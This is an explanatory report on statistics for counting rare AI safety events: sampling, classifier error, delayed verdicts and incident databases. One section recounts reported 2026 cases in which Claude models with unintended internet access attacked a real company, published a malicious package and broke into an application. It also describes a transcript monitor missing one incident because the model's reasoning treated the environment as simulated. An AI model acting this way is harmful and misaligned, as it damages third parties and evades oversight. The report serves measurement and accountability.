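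Adding too many labels causes a different fault. OpenTelemetry's metrics software can limit how many combinations of labels it tracks. Datadog warns that once a metric passes the limit, its total stays correct but the excess measurements lose all their labels. If the team had also labelled each count with an account identifier, a surge in new accounts could cause refusals to lose their labels. The chart of refusals would then fall while the chart of all requests looked normal.

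### The weighted estimator and its variance

Let *π* be the chance that the pipeline keeps a given record, and let *y* be the amount the record adds to the count, such as 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else. The estimate is

estimated total = sum of *y*/*π* over the kept records

The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, from survey statistics, estimates a total by dividing each sampled record's value by its chance of selection and adding up the results. It is correct on average because a record with a 1% chance of selection contributes 100 times its value 1% of the time. Every record must have some chance of selection, since no weight can make up for a group that the sampler never keeps.

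Ertl's variance formula shows how far the estimate is likely to be from the truth. If the sampler chooses independently for each event, then

variance = sum of *y*² × (1/*π* − 1) over all events, kept or not

At 1% sampling, the invented service's 2,000 refusals leave about 20 records. The variance of the weighted estimate is 2,000 × 99, or 198,000, and its square root, the standard error, is about 445. The 95% margin is roughly 870 refusals either way, so the service could refuse 2,000 requests and publish an estimate anywhere from about 1,100 to 2,900. An analyst would need a gap of more than 1,200 refusals, or about 60%, to be reasonably sure that two days differed.

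The analyst doesn't know the true count, so they estimate the variance by summing *y*²(1 − *π*)/*π*² over the kept records. A day with 12 kept refusal records at 1% sampling gives an estimate of 1,200 refusals, with a standard error of about 345.

The margin is wider if the sampler keeps or drops whole conversations. The 2,000 refusals occurred in 800 conversations, an average of 2.5 each. If every conversation had exactly that average, the variance would be 800 × 2.5² × 99 and the standard error about 704. Refusals are spread unevenly across real conversations, which makes the standard error larger. If 150 conversations had nine refusals each and the other 650 had one, it would be about 1,126.

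Sampling whole conversations is still necessary for violations that a reviewer can recognise only by reading several messages together. OpenTelemetry's specification allows this by letting a program give every trace in a conversation the same random value. If 800 conversations were actually affected, the estimate of that number would have a standard error of about 281.

Analysts can also widen the margin of error by discarding usable data. Suppose a service keeps 10% of the spans that record refusals but only 0.1% of another span in the same traces. An analyst who counts only complete traces has to weight each refusal by 1,000, which gives a standard error of about 1,413. Counting every refusal span that was kept, with a weight of 10, reduces the standard error to about 134, even if the rest of the trace is missing. Ertl's method extends this to questions that involve several spans. To count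 refusals followed by a fallback, for example, the analyst needs both spans and should weight each pair by the larger of their two weights.

Raising the sampling rate for all requests means storing many more records. The invented service would have to keep one request in six to bring the standard error for refusals down to 100. Keeping every refusal and sampling the rest would mean storing far fewer records, provided the sampling rule can detect refusals.

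### Keeping every error and 1% of the rest

Many tail-sampling rules select traces based on errors. A common use, according to gouthamve.dev, is to keep every trace with an error and a fixed percentage of the rest. This helps engineers find faults, but it can mislead anyone who calculates a refusal rate from the sampled traces.

The invented service has 5,000 server errors in its million requests, and the rule keeps all of them. Refusals don't count as errors, so the rule treats them as ordinary traffic and keeps 1% of them.

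| | Requests | Records kept | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server errors | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 |
| Refusals | 2,000 | 20 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Ordinary answers | 993,000 | 9,930 | 100 | 993,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 14,950 | | 1,000,000 |

Refusals are 20 of the 14,950 records, or 0.134%, although the service refused 0.2% of requests. The unweighted share also depends on the number of errors. If server errors doubled to 10,000 the next day and refusals stayed at 2,000, the refusal share would fall to about 0.101%, and the model would appear more permissive because of an outage.

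Suppose the team notices this and adds a rule to keep all refusals. The store now holds 2,000 refusals among 16,930 records, and the unweighted share rises from 0.134% to 11.8%. With the right weights, the share is 0.2% with or without the new rule. The new rule is still much better, because keeping every refusal removes the sampling error from the refusal count.

Overlapping rules make the weights harder to work out. In a worked example for its tail sampling processor, OpenTelemetry keeps 1% of traces from one noisy part of a service and all traces with an error. A trace from the noisy part that contains an error is certain to be kept, so its weight is 1, even if it also passes the 1% rule. A refusal in a trace where an earlier attempt ended in a server error also has a weight of 1, so weighting every refusal by 100 would overcount those refusals by a factor of 100.

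### When the sample contains none

A sample can easily miss a rare event. If *K* events occur and the pipeline keeps each with probability *p*, independently, the chance that it keeps none is (1 − *p*)^*K*. Suppose 30 jailbreaks succeed against the invented service in one day. At 1% sampling, there is a 74% chance that the store contains none of them. With each kept record weighted by 100, the estimate would be zero on about three such days in four and at least 100 on the others, so it would never be close to the true count of 30.

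The usual variance calculation doesn't help on a day with no recorded events, because it gives a standard error of zero. The analyst can instead use the rule of three, which gives an upper limit of about 3/*p* events. At 1% sampling, a day with no recorded jailbreaks is compatible with up to about 300 jailbreaks. A week with none recorded has the same limit for the whole week, or about 43 a day. If the sampler keeps whole conversations, the limit is 300 conversations, each of which might contain several jailbreaks.

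### Oversampling suspicious traffic

Human review usually limits sample size more than storage does. If reviewers can read 10,000 of the invented service's million requests and choose them at random, they will find about 5 of the 500 violations, and the standard error of the estimated total will be about 222. They can get a more precise estimate by using a classifier's score to choose which requests to read. Suppose the score divides the day's traffic into three bands.

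| Score | Requests | Violations | Requests read | Weight | Violations found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2,000 | 350 | 2,000 | 1 | 350 |
| Medium | 38,000 | 100 | 2,000 | 19 | 5.3 |
| Low | 960,000 | 50 | 6,000 | 160 | 0.3 |

Weighting each violation by the inverse of its chance of selection gives an estimate of 500 violations on average, with a standard error of about 99, less than half that of the random sample for the same amount of reading. Without weights, the reviewers would report that 3.6% of the requests they read broke the rules, about 70 times the true rate.

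Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the low band. On 73% of days, reviewers would find no violations there and the estimate would be around 450. On the other days, each violation they found would add 160. Dropping the low band would make the daily figure steadier, but the service would have no evidence about violations that its classifier scores as harmless, including jailbreaks designed to look harmless. A better approach is to publish the high and medium bands as a daily count and estimate the low band from a month or more of reviews.

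The team must save each request's chance of selection when it samples the request. If engineers retrain the classifier halfway through the month, the bands will change, and nobody can reliably work out the old weights from the new scores.

### Correcting for classifier error

A company could avoid sampling by having a classifier label every request, but even a low error rate can make a count of rare events badly wrong. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of violations (its sensitivity) and passes 99.5% of harmless requests (its specificity). If 500 of a million requests are violations, it flags 450 of them and about 5,000 harmless requests. The total of about 5,450 is nearly eleven times the true number of violations, and only 8% of the flags are correct. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the general formula for the share of flags that are correct,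 which epidemiologists call the positive predictive value.

Epidemiologists have the same problem with medical tests, and their standard correction is the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it by writing the flagged share as the sum of true and false positives, then solving for the true share:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

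Here the flagged share is 0.545%, so the true share is (0.00545 − 0.005)/0.895, or about 0.05%, which is 500 requests. The formula fails if the classifier flags harmless requests as often as violations, because the denominator is then zero.

The correction depends heavily on the specificity. If the company assumed 99.6% instead of 99.5%, the corrected count would be about 1,600, and at 99.4% it would be about minus 600. To measure specificity, the company has to run the classifier on requests that people have confirmed as harmless. With 10,000 such requests, the uncertainty about specificity alone would give the corrected count a standard error of almost 800. Reducing the standard error to 50 would take about 2.5 million labelled requests, more than two days' traffic.

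Some standard methods leave this uncertainty out. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* lists several ways to put a confidence interval around the estimate, and most treat sensitivity and specificity as known. Rogan and Gladen's interval allows for uncertainty in both but performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation.

The correction can also go out of date. *From case counts to probability sampling*, a 2026 simulation of disease surveillance, combines weighted samples with the Rogan–Gladen correction and notes that the estimator is asymptotically unbiased if the test's characteristics stay constant, which a safety classifier's probably won't. If a new group of customers, such as security researchers, raised the false-positive rate from 0.5% to 0.6%, the classifier would raise about 1,000 more flags a day even if the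 number of violations stayed the same. A company that kept using the old specificity would wrongly report a surge in violations.

When violations are rare, it is usually better to have people review requests the classifier flags and count the violations they confirm. Reviewing a random 500 of the 5,450 flagged requests would give an estimate of 450 true violations, with a standard error of about 64, and would not require knowing the classifier's specificity. Reviewers would still need to sample unflagged requests to look for the 50 violations the classifier missed.

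### Published prevalence estimates

YouTube estimates its violative view rate, the share of views that go to videos that break its rules, by sending a sample of videos to human reviewers. For the last quarter of 2020, it reported a range of 0.16% to 0.18%. If this was a 95% interval from a simple random sample, the sample must have contained several hundred thousand views. The range describes sampling error, but reviewers can also disagree about what breaks the rules. YouTube has also said that the rate may rise temporarily after it changes a policy.

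In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of a mental-health emergency related to psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. With around 800 million weekly users, the two user shares come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

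OpenAI gave percentages without margins of error and warned that, because these conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement could change the figures significantly. For example, a method that wrongly flagged 0.07% of unaffected users would produce the whole psychosis and mania figure even if nobody showed any signs. The estimates are therefore better evidence that such conversations occur on a large scale than of exactly how many people have them. A later change from 0.07% to 0.05% would mean little unless OpenAI had measured both the same way.

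A large sample reduces sampling error but doesn't correct labelling errors. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes three studies by outside researchers, each based on about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. A behaviour present in 0.1% of conversations would appear about 250 times in such a sample, with a sampling error of about 16. But Claude wrote the labels, under instructions that favoured clear descriptions of harm, and Anthropic says the tool flags some conversations that are not concerning. If Claude is asked to name a problem in every conversation and has no "nothing notable" option, it will find a problem in all of them.

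Anthropic advises against using the resulting groups to make strong claims about how common a harm is, and recommends classifiers with fixed categories for that purpose. The samples also leave out business and API customers, so they can't support an estimate for all Claude traffic. To protect privacy, Anthropic drops any group with too few users or conversations, so a rare kind of misuse can be in the sample but missing from the published results.

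## Counting when records, verdicts and discoveries arrive late

A count can also be wrong because somebody took it too early. Records wait in queues, reviewers need days to reach a verdict, and a company may discover a serious incident months after it happened. Late records eventually reach the store, so the count for a given day keeps changing after the day is over.

### Event time and processing time

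Event time is when something happened, and processing time is when the pipeline recorded or judged it. If a refusal happens at 23:58 on Monday and its record reaches the store at 00:03 on Tuesday, the refusal counts toward Monday by event time and Tuesday by processing time.

A five-minute delay rarely matters to a daily count, but an outage can shift many records to the next day. Suppose the invented service's collector stops forwarding records at 22:00 on Monday and catches up after 01:00 on Tuesday, without losing any. Refusals appear to rise 18%, from about 1,833 on Monday to 2,167 on Tuesday, if they are counted by processing time, although both days have 2,000 by event time.

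Event time is better for studying behaviour, though it depends on the clock of the machine that wrote the record. A policy violation has at least three times: when the user sent the message, when the record reached the store, and when a reviewer confirmed the violation. A chart based on confirmation times mostly reflects when reviewers work. If they take Sunday off, the chart will show no violations on Sunday and a surge on Monday.

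### Watermarks and late records

A job that counts by event time needs a rule for when a day is complete enough to total. Programs that count records as they arrive usually use a watermark, a moving estimate of the event time up to which all records have probably arrived. A simple method is to keep the watermark ten minutes behind the latest event time seen so far. When a record stamped 00:10 on Tuesday arrives, the watermark reaches midnight and the job totals Monday.

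A record stamped Monday is late if it arrives after the job has closed Monday's count. The job can discard it, add it to Tuesday, or reopen Monday and publish a revised total. Discarding it leaves the count permanently too low, and adding it to Tuesday brings back the problems of counting by processing time. Revising the total is best for a safety count, as long as every program that uses the total replaces the old figure with the new one. If the job publishes 1,950 refusals for Monday and later corrects it to 2,000, a table that adds the two figures will show 3,950.

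A single fast clock can make the job total a day too early. Suppose one server's clock is an hour ahead. At 23:10 on Monday, it sends a record stamped 00:10 on Tuesday, and the job totals Monday with 50 minutes still to go. If the job discards late records, it loses about 69 refusals. A more careful design keeps a separate watermark for each server and uses the slowest, so one fast clock can't end the day early. But a server that crashes and sends nothing can then keep the job from totaling the day, so the job also needs a limit on how long it will wait.

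Software-generated records usually arrive within ten minutes. Human verdicts can take a week or more, and a team watching for an attack can't wait that long for every figure.

### Why the latest days look safer

Suppose reviewers at the invented service eventually confirm 500 violations from each day. They have confirmed 300 of them by the end of that day, 425 by the end of the next day, and 485 after a week. Completeness here means the share of eventually confirmed violations that reviewers have confirmed so far, so it depends on how long after the day the count is made.

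| Delay | Known violations | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| End of the same day | 300 | 60% |
| End of the next day | 425 | 85% |
| One week | 485 | 97% |
| Final total | 500 | 100% |

A chart drawn tonight will show 485 violations for the same day last week, 425 for yesterday and 300 for today. Violations seem to have fallen by 38% in a week, although users broke the rules exactly as often. Tomorrow, today's figure will rise to 425 and a new low point will appear at the end of the chart, so anyone who looks only at the latest chart will see a decline every day.

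The same effect can hide a real increase. If violations rise 60% to 800 today, but reviewers have confirmed only 60% of them by tonight, the chart will show 480, almost the same as last week's 485.

Turning the count into a rate doesn't help, because the request total is complete within minutes but the violation count is not. Tonight's violation rate is 300 out of 1,000,000, or 0.03%, and it will eventually rise to 0.05%.

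The simplest remedy is to compare days at the same age. Tonight's 300 should be compared with the count reviewers had on the same evening last week. This is possible only if the team stores the time of each verdict or saves a copy of each day's count, because a database that overwrites old figures keeps no record of what the count was on a given evening.

### Estimating the final total

If completeness at each delay is stable, an analyst can estimate the final total without waiting:

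estimated final total = violations known so far / completeness at that delay

In the example, 300/0.60, 425/0.85 and 485/0.97 all equal 500, but the early estimates are less precise. If each violation had the same independent chance of being known by a given time, the standard error would be about 18 violations on the first evening, 9 a day later and 4 after a week. The real errors would be larger because reviewers tend to work through similar cases in batches.

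The completeness figures must come from days whose totals have settled, so they may be out of date. Actuaries have the same problem with insurance claims that customers haven't reported yet, and they reduce it by splitting the delay into steps. Here, the count grows by a factor of 1.42 from the first evening to the second, 1.14 from then until the end of the week, and 1.03 after that. Multiplying the three gives 1.67, and 300 × 1.67 is again about 500. Last week's data can show whether the first factor has changed, and only the last factor has to come from much older days.

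A new classifier can make the old completeness figures out of date. Suppose it brings violations to reviewers sooner, so that they know about 400 of the 500 by the first evening. Dividing 400 by the old 60% gives an estimate of 667, a false rise of a third. If the new classifier also finds violations that the old one would have missed, the final totals before and after the change aren't comparable either.

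A review backlog causes the opposite error. Suppose reviewers can confirm at most 300 violations a day, and an attack raises the true number to 1,000. They still confirm 300 by the evening, so the formula still gives 500, half the real figure. The best warning sign is the number of cases awaiting review, which the team should publish next to the estimate.

Completeness can also vary between kinds of violation. The 60% might be an average of 90% for blatant violations and 30% for schemes spread over many messages, with equal numbers of each. If users switched entirely to such schemes, reviewers would know about only 150 of the 500 by the evening, and dividing by 60% would give an estimate of 250. The team can avoid this error by estimating each kind separately, if it has enough cases.

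The formula fails for very rare events because a count of zero divided by 0.60 is still zero. If two serious violations happened today, there is a 16% chance that reviewers will know about neither by tonight. Totals can also fall, since a provider may overturn some verdicts on appeal.

### A filter whose verdict follows the text

Even a delay of a few seconds can distort a count. Microsoft's *Content filtering* describes two ways to check an answer as the model streams it to the user. By default, the service holds back each chunk of text until the filter has passed it. With the asynchronous filter, the service sends the text immediately and checks it in parallel. If the filter finds a violation, the service stops the stream, but Microsoft guarantees only that the violation signal will come within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. That is roughly 150 to 200 English words, so a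 short answer can reach the user in full before the filter's verdict arrives.

The verdicts arrive in separate messages that contain no new text. Each one gives the range of characters it applies to, and the `check_offset` field shows how much of the text the filter has fully checked. In Microsoft's sample of a harmless answer, the finish reason `stop` arrives before the last verdict. A program that saves its record when `stop` arrives would leave out that verdict.

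Several verdicts can also apply to the same text. In another of Microsoft's samples, a user asks for the lyrics to "Hey Jude". The first verdict on characters 65 to 1,056 clears them of hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The next verdict, on the same characters, reports protected material and ends the stream with `content_filter`. A job that kept only the first verdict on each stretch of text would record this answer as safe.

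The application should keep the record open until the stream closes, then save the most serious verdict. Some answers never receive a verdict, and the record needs a separate value for them. According to Microsoft, even without an outage, a request goes through unfiltered if the filter can't finish in time, so heavy load alone could produce unchecked answers.

### Requests with no verdict yet

Analysts often store requests in one table and verdicts in another, then join the two by request ID. If the join keeps every request, those that reviewers haven't judged yet will have a blank verdict. A query that labels a request "violation" if the verdict is "violation", and "safe" otherwise, will count the unjudged requests as safe.

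Suppose the invented service sends 10,000 of the day's requests to reviewers, including all 500 violations. By evening, they have judged 6,000 requests and confirmed 300 violations.

| Treatment of the 4,000 requests without a verdict | Share that break the rules |
|---|---|
| Count them as safe | 3% |
| Leave them out | 5% |
| Count them as violations | 43% |

The final share will be 5%, so leaving out the unjudged requests gives the right answer here. This works only if reviewers take requests in random order. If they had started with the most suspicious requests and found the same 300 violations in the first 4,000, leaving out the rest would have given 7.5%. The 3% and 43% are the lowest and highest possible values regardless of the order.

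SQL, the standard language for database queries, makes the mistake easy to miss. Comparing a blank with a value gives a result that is neither true nor false, so a query for verdicts not equal to "violation" skips the blanks and finds 5,700 safe requests. The "safe otherwise" rule finds 9,700 in the same tables.

The query should use four labels: violation, safe, pending and never checked. It should also run again for recent days, because otherwise a pending request that the job once labelled "safe" will keep that label after a reviewer confirms a violation.

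### Anthropic's search for runs that had reached the internet

With incidents, the delay can last for months, and nobody may know that a verdict is missing. Anthropic took eleven months to notice that flags from its human feedback platforms were missing, and about seven months to discover one of its most serious testing incidents.

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic began checking its own tests two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Within a day, Anthropic had identified three incidents in six runs. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account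 on 30 July.

All six runs used test environments from Irregular, an outside company that builds cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. In the last, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

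The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic later said that it had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but had generally run automated reviews only on a sample of transcripts afterwards. A review of a random 1% of runs would have had a 94% chance of missing all six. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed the activity, so they could not have reported it.

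US Representative Casar (2026) complained in a letter of 2 September that Anthropic had not fully answered two questions that matter for the count: which period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, and whether the company could now confirm that these three incidents were the only ones.

A week later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed a fourth incident. The July review had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts, because there were many of them and Anthropic wanted to publish quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found this set in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The set contained an incident from January 2026 that involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

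Anthropic then ran a much wider search, covering about 481 million transcripts, including training environments, subagent logs, many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, and everything from its Frontier Red Team. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%, for signs of internet access such as web addresses and public IP addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. According to Anthropic, the search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

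| Date of publication | Transcripts searched | Incidents | Runs | Earliest known incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July 2026 | 141,006 | 3 | 6 | April 2026 |
| 9 September 2026 | About 481 million | 4 | 7 | January 2026 |

The published count for January was therefore zero until September. Dividing by completeness could not have corrected the count, because that method needs a history of similar discoveries and Anthropic had none. A monthly chart of these incidents needs a last-updated date, as does any public database that adds old cases late.

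The two searches also have very different denominators. Six runs out of 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, while seven out of 481 million is about 1 in 69 million. The second rate is almost 3,000 times lower only because Anthropic added hundreds of millions of transcripts, many from work unrelated to hacking. Neither rate is a good estimate of how often a model with accidental internet access attacks a real system. A good estimate would divide by the number of runs in which the connection was open and the model had a reason to use it.

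### Verdicts that changed after publication

Anthropic also revised its judgement of incidents it had already counted. In July, it described the three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, arguing that the models had believed they were in a simulation. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way about the evidence and pursued their task recklessly. A database that sorts incidents by cause could have filed all three under "operational failure" in July and would then have had to reclassify them in September.

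On 10 September, Anthropic also corrected its statement that the internal research model had broken into several neighbouring systems. The model had tried to access several but succeeded with only one. A count of compromised systems based on the first version would have been too high, even though the number of incidents was right.

Further revisions may follow. METR agreed to investigate all four incidents independently, with access to Anthropic's employees and to transcripts from outside the incident periods. Anthropic wrote that the initial agreement would run for eight weeks and that the two sides could extend it. As of 23 November 2026, *Updates*, METR's list of its publications, included no report on these incidents. This is weak evidence that METR had not published one, because the list also omits its investigation of OpenAI. Until METR's findings appear, the count of four incidents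 in seven runs is based on Anthropic's own searches.

### What the null result supports

The recall of a search is the share of real cases that it finds. Anthropic's wider search found all four of the incidents that the company already knew about, but four cases are too few to show that its recall is high. If the search finds each incident independently with probability *ρ*, the chance that it finds all four is *ρ*^4. Setting this equal to 5% gives

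*ρ* = 0.05^(1/4), or about 0.47

At 95% confidence, the result shows only that recall is above about 47%. Counting the seven runs separately would raise this lower limit to 65%, but four of them attacked the same company in the same test, so a search that found one would probably find the others. To show that recall is above 90%, the search would have to find 29 out of 29 known incidents.

The same reasoning puts an upper limit on how many incidents the search may have missed. If the transcripts contain *K* unknown incidents, the chance that the search finds none of them is (1 − *ρ*)^*K*. With a recall of 47%, the search would miss all of them about 8% of the time if there were four, and about 4% of the time if there were five. At the usual 5% threshold, finding nothing new is therefore compatible with up to four more incidents. If recall were 90%, it would be compatible with only one.

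These limits are probably too optimistic, because Anthropic designed the search after it knew about all four incidents. A scan for web addresses and public IP addresses will find cases in which a model visibly used the internet, but it could miss an incident if the software cut the transcript short or failed to save a command's output. The four known cases can't show how well the search finds incidents of a different kind.

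Claude's part in the review is another possible weakness. Anthropic tested a different Claude-based monitor, which it uses on internal work, on the three incidents from July. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions and would probably have missed that incident, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions. The monitor would have caught the incident with the internal research model, but probably only because that model wrote about the harm. The wider search did find the Mythos 5 incident, but a model that reviews transcripts may still tend to miss the incidents in which another model argued most convincingly that the environment was simulated.

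Reading a random sample of the roughly 472 million transcripts that the first scan discarded would reveal little about how many incidents it missed. If people read 3,000 and found no incidents, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.1%, or about 472,000 transcripts with incidents. Lowering that limit to ten transcripts would require reading more than 140 million. It would be far more efficient to have people who don't know how the filter works write 29 varied fake incident transcripts and mix them in with the real ones. If the search found all 29, that would show a recall of at least 90% for incidents like those.

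The null result makes it unlikely that the 481 million transcripts contain dozens of similar incidents with visible signs of internet use. It is much weaker evidence that the total is exactly four. It also does not rule out milder cases, since Anthropic's statement covers only incidents of similar or worse severity.

### Estimating what two searches both missed

Capture-recapture, a method ecologists developed for counting animals, uses the overlap between two searches to estimate how many cases both missed. An ecologist catches and marks some fish in a lake, releases them, and later makes a second catch. If the second catch includes half of the marked fish, it probably contains about half of all the fish in the lake.

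Suppose one team searches a company's transcripts and finds 40 incidents. A second team searches the same transcripts by a different method and finds 30, of which 20 are also on the first team's list. The second team found 20 of the first team's 40 incidents, so its recall seems to be 50%. If it also found 50% of all incidents, its 30 finds imply a total of 60:

estimated total = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

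The two lists contain 50 different incidents, so both teams missed an estimated 10 others. The standard error is about 5, so the total could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to about 70.

The method assumes that the two searches are independent, meaning that an incident on the first team's list is no more or less likely than any other to be on the second team's. In practice, both teams tend to find the obvious cases. Suppose there are 100 incidents, and 40 left no web address in the transcript. If both teams search for web addresses, neither can find those 40. If the first team finds 40 of the other 60 and the second finds 30, with 20 in common, the method would estimate 60 incidents instead of 100, and the teams couldn't detect the error from their lists.

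Other mistakes make the estimate too high. The overlap will be too small if the second team skips transcripts that the first has already dealt with, or if the two teams describe the same incident too differently for anyone to match the reports. If the analyst fails to match 5 of the 20 shared incidents, the overlap falls to 15 and the estimate rises to 80.

The formula gives a total of 3 × 4 / 3, or 4, for Anthropic's two searches. It always gives the size of the longer list when that list contains everything on the shorter one, so this result doesn't confirm that nothing is missing. Anthropic also designed the second search after seeing the first one's results, so the two are far from independent.

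A more useful second list would come from records that don't depend on the transcripts. It could come from the test environments' network logs, which would show connections to outside addresses whatever the model wrote about them. Casar asked Anthropic whether anyone had collected such logs and who was responsible for reviewing them. The records of outside services are another possible source. The package registry's own security systems removed Mythos 5's malicious upload within an hour, weeks before Anthropic began looking for it.

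## Merging reports into incidents in public databases

Like logging pipelines, public incident databases suffer from duplication, loss, sampling and delay. A second news article about an event is a duplicate, and an event that nobody describes in public is missing from the database. Journalists and editors choose which events to cover, so the records are a sample. Analysts can't weight that sample to recover the true total because nobody knows each event's chance of selection. Editors also add many incidents months or years after they happened.

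Duplicate reports are harder to remove here than in software, because two newspapers that cover the same crash don't attach a shared identifier to their articles. A person or a language model has to read both articles and decide whether they describe the same crash.

### Reports, incidents, variants and issues

The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, takes submissions from the public, and human editors review them. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, distinguish four kinds of entry:

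- A report is a source document, such as a news article or court filing.
- An incident is an alleged event in which an AI system helped to cause harm or near harm. Each one has a numbered record, the incident ID, to which editors attach reports.
- A variant is a separate event that involves the same system as a known incident, with similar causes and similar harms.
- An issue is an alleged harm that has yet to occur or that nobody has yet detected, such as a vulnerability that no attacker has used.

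The last two categories date from December 2022. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) explained that reports of risks without a harmful event had piled up in the review queue. They also expected generative models to cause an almost vertical rise in incidents, and planned to use variants to handle the volume.

A new article about a known event becomes another report on the existing incident, as does a later lawsuit, recall or regulator's notice. Under the guide's "do not guess" rule, an editor who can't tell whether two reports describe the same event keeps the report and asks for a review. This is sensible because a wrong merge hides a real event and a wrong split creates a duplicate incident, but the total may be one too low until someone decides.

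Editors can also give a repeated event its own incident ID if filing it as a variant would obscure a different place, actor or institutional response. If the system behind either event is unknown, the guide recommends linking the two as related incidents.

As a result, incidents vary enormously in size. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), published in August, lists as separate incidents two Florida cases in which scammers used AI-generated images of a missing dog. In November, the front page of the AI Incident Database listed a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly defrauded more than 20,000 people as one incident. It also grouped three October events into one incident, in which AI agents run by a testing company, Trajectory Labs, interacted with the staff and website of the research group Epoch AI. The number of incidents is therefore a poor measure of the number of people harmed.

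One event can also be part of two incidents. The guide lets editors keep one record for a whole disinformation campaign and another for a single deepfake within it, if each is useful on its own. The same report can support both. An analyst who totals the incidents by ID will count that deepfake twice unless they check the links between related incidents.

Whether an event counts as near harm depends on who or what prevented the injury. It counts if a nearby worker cuts the power to a dangerous robot, but usually not if the robot detects its own fault and shuts down. Replacing human intervention with automatic shutdown would improve safety, but it could also lower a manufacturer's incident count even if its robots malfunctioned just as often, so the count doesn't measure malfunctions.

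### Cases that the editors found ambiguous

Paeth, Atherton and colleagues work on the AI Incident Database and its classification schemes. For *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), they looked for incidents that had strained their rules and found four overlapping problems.

Some incidents have no clear beginning or end. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process, and the harm continued long afterwards, since many children went into foster care. The database records the scandal as one incident, but each family's case could also count as a separate incident.

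Other systems fail repeatedly in nearly the same way. News coverage of car crashes often lacks the technical details needed to tell one failure from another. One incident in the database covers a US investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. Chatbots make the problem worse, because an error in a tiny share of conversations can reach thousands of people.

Harm can also be spread so widely that no individual victim can be identified. In one case in the database, YouTube's recommendations allegedly showed more election-fraud content to people who already doubted the result. The editors decided to index such cases but acknowledge that they are among the hardest to compare with others.

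Finally, some facts are unavailable, either because the company hasn't published its logs or because the logs never existed. Paeth and colleagues conclude that even mandatory reporting would leave gaps, which fits the earlier case of unlogged agents at Anthropic.

The study is good evidence that these problems exist, but it doesn't estimate how often editors merge or split incidents wrongly. Measuring that would require a second group of editors to sort a random sample of reports without seeing the existing incident IDs.

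### Reports per incident

The ratio of reports to incidents shows how badly someone would overcount by treating every article as a new event.

| Date | Incidents | Reports | Reports per incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Over 750 | Over 3,000 | About 4 |
| 10 March 2025 | 962 | 4,743 | 4.9 |
| Mid-November 2026 | IDs up to 1828 | No total on the front page | Unknown |

The 2024 figures come from Paeth and colleagues. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) provides the March 2025 figures, which are based on a download of the whole database. The highest ID in November only approximates the number of incidents, because merging duplicates retires some IDs. Anyone who needs the current ratio can calculate it from the database's downloadable snapshots.

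Incidents average five reports each, but Richards and colleagues found between 1 and 58 per incident. Counting reports therefore gives a famous case up to 58 times the weight of an obscure one.

The ratio seems to have risen between the first two dates, but the size of the change is uncertain because the 2024 figures are round numbers. The cause is also unclear. Journalists may have written more about each event, editors may have attached more late articles to old incidents, or editors may have merged reports more aggressively. A change in the ratio is therefore a reason to inspect the merging process, but by itself it is not evidence of how dangerous AI systems have become.

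### How the OECD monitor clusters news

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a largely automated alternative. It separates incidents, which caused actual harm, from hazards, which could plausibly lead to it. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process:

1. Event Registry, a company that processes over 150,000 news articles a day, groups articles about the same happening into an "event". The OECD retrieves events tagged with AI-related concepts.
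2. A small language model removes events that seem irrelevant. A larger one uses a summary of each remaining event to label it an incident, a hazard or unrelated.
3. The models then label each article from its own text, and the event takes the most common label. If two of three articles describe a hazard, the event becomes a hazard even if the summary suggested an incident.
4. Another model writes a title, summary and other details from three articles by different outlets.
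5. The software compares the new summary with those already in the monitor and finds the ten closest. A language model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. If not, the monitor creates a new entry.

The comparison in the last step uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The similarity of two embeddings **u** and **v** is the cosine of the angle between them:

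similarity = (**u** · **v**) / (|**u**| |**v**|)

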